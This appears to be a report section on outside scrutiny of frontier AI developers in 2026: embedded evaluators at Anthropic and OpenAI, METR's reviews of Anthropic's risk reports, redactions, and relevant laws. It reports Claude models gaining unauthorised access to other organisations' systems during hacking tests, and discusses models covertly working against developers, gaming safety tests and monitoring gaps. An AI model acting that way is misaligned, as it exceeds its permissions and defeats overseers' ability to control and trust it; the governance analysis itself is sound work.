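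Real founders care about more than money, and most would presumably refuse a 4% chance of killing a million people. But their refusal depends on their character and on how accurately they estimate the risk. A founder who badly wants to launch may honestly believe that a 4% risk is 0.1%.

Boeing's leaders also had reasons to fear a disaster, but that fear did not prevent the failures that led to the crashes. The crashes cost the company about $20 billion, and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job, though he left with stock and pension benefits worth more than $60 million.

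Fear of damaging its reputation deters a company more when people can trace the harm to that company, as they could trace the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing. This fear is a weaker deterrent when a founder expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model, because the founder may then believe that the disaster will happen anyway and that waiting will only lose the company customers before it does.

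## Whether outsiders can check a decision the company keeps

The people who approve a model may gain from its release, so it would help if people with no stake in it also examined the evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this. Outside researchers work on the companies' premises and publish findings, but the companies still decide whether to release a model. The researchers can only contradict a company, and to do that they must see enough evidence to know that the company is wrong and be free to explain why.

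### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Testers who receive only a model also cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

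In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

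A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
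| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and monitoring records | OpenAI can seek redactions; findings from staff conversations need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can seek redactions; no results on models used only internally |
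| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers | Reports mainly to those researchers, but publishes some findings |

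OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

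That restriction could keep assessors from hearing about the kind of warning that OpenAI's leaders missed in 2026. An outsider who could read internal messages might have come across the May sighting of the agents' message board by accident, while one limited to a list of approved contacts would have had to ask the right person. Staff may also hesitate to approach assessors after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact.

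OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce can ask for more access too, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. However, assessors can't request a document they don't know exists.

Apollo Research may also publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This guards against publishing rumors as findings. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact, although Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI declined. The right to explain such limits is an essential part of the agreement, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards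 Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Each company chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, whom it may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, and METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's research may well make models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is less useful as a check on them.

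Google took part in a more limited exercise in February and March 2026, when it, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic published its first risk report of this kind as practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating of the risk one step, to low.

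Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed. It also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited misalignment. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the controls would prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have a pervasive hidden misalignment.

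METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

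METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

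METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. Its reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows an early case for safety to rely heavily on what models cannot do, but recommends that developers rely more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence that models do not tend to deceive once the danger is harder to rule out. METR found Anthropic's monitoring and its evidence about misalignment lacking.

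METR worked only from Anthropic's report, so it could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but had little chance of discovering evidence Anthropic had overlooked.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR looked more closely at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Doubling the pace of progress can put a model past the company's threshold for automated research. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant but below that level.

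Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version would not have guessed from Anthropic's wording that the result was so close to two.

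In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not have to accept this view, because under its policy the company determines whether a model has reached the threshold for automated research.

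METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might worsen the race that worries both organisations. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

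Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. Financial auditors can apply shared accounting standards, but METR must often rely on its own judgement, which researchers elsewhere can't test or improve if the evidence stays secret.

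### When Anthropic must invite a review

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each find that the public version omits too much, but the LTBT's trustees cannot declare that a model has crossed the threshold. So if Anthropic places a model at 1.97, below the threshold, this rule does not require a review, however much of the report is redacted. To get one, the trustees would have to use their separate power to order a review.

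The trustees must approve the reviewers, so management cannot choose a sympathetic one by itself, though it can decide which names the trustees see. Neither reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there.

Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trustees, and may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers comment on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the full review finished before directors and trustees consider the report, when it would be far more useful to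 them.

About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This check would show, for example, whether the trustees received a report promptly, but not whether the executives were right to approve it.

### What outside scrutiny has turned up

Preparing transcripts for METR led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed, before METR had read any of them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Staff had found these incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment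 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

METR criticized the February 2026 Risk Report more directly. It read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) published the updated review alongside its original review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed.

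In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI replied that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

In these cases, outsiders, or the expectation that outsiders would check, brought out facts that executives had missed or described too favourably. It is not publicly known whether any of this changed a decision by Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

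### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the company's use of outside assessors and its internal governance for making sure staff follow these procedures. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

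New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, must set out in advance which risks they will accept and who is responsible for managing them. In many cases, they must also bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the underlying duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning at Anthropic's current rate, 3% would be about $2 billion.

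No regulator is publicly known to have penalised a company for departing from its own decision procedure. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned something close to this, but no penalty is publicly known to have followed. A company can also change the procedure. In California it can do this without the state's permission, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

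These laws therefore make it riskier for a company to misdescribe how it makes decisions, and they give someone outside the company a reason to check. They do less to protect the outside reviews described above. Anthropic covers SB 53 compliance in a document separate from the RSP, so a regulator could probably enforce the RSP's promises about reviewers only as far as that document repeats them.

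### Facts for the guardians, or a better-looking certificate?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

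Gyges is right about who holds the power. Gyges's argument about independence is harder to reconcile with what METR has since published, because a captured evaluator would have had little reason to call Anthropic's report far from adequate or to tell readers how much evidence was missing. But METR agreed in both of its reviews of the August report that the risk was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who concluded that a model about to earn billions was too dangerous to release.

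Published findings would also come too late to settle the two-week case. The RSP gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. To affect the launch, an assessor would have to warn somebody who could delay it. OpenAI's agreement allows this by letting Transluce raise concerns directly with the SSC, which will also get Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models that the public may not see. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to giving guardians information that executives have not filtered.

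The assessors' narrow scopes would still leave a gap. All four assessors at OpenAI concentrate on misaligned models in training and internal use, so the barely tested biological filter falls outside their work. METR might notice the unmonitored training runs, but only if they were part of the one run it was studying. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also evaluates Anthropic's models, would be a good fit to examine the Anthropic safety staff's concern about the filter. However, it has less access than METR and less freedom to publish. Anthropic's trustees could ask for a private review of a Risk Report, but they would first have to know that something needed reviewing.

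An outside review can also make a decision look sounder than it is. Anthropic's executives could truthfully tell the trustees that METR agreed the risk from misaligned models was low, which would reassure trustees who heard nothing more. But METR's agreement depended mostly on what the models could not yet do. Trustees who read the review would learn this and could ask the executives what they will rely on when the next model can do those things.
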